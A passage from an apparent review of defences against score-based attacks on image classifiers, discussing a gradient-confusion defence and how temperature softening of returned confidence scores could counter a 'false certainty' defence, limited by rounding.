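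In the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that changes what attackers can infer about the gradient from the scores. It reports that the defence lowers the success of four attacks, even when attackers adapt to it, with no loss of accuracy on clean images and about 15% more computing time. These attacks aim to change a prediction, so the result may not apply to attacks that reconstruct a face.

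A black-box attacker could adapt to false certainty with a simple calculation. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature $t$ has the same effect as transforming the confidence scores:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

An attacker can soften the scores with a temperature $t$ using only the returned values. With $t = 35$, the highest temperature Zhang and colleagues used, scores of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001 become about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.30. Softening helped PPA in their white-box experiment, but they did not try it with a black-box attack, where its effect would depend on how many decimals the service returns. Rounding the three original scores to two decimals gives 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00, and no temperature can recover the difference between the last two.
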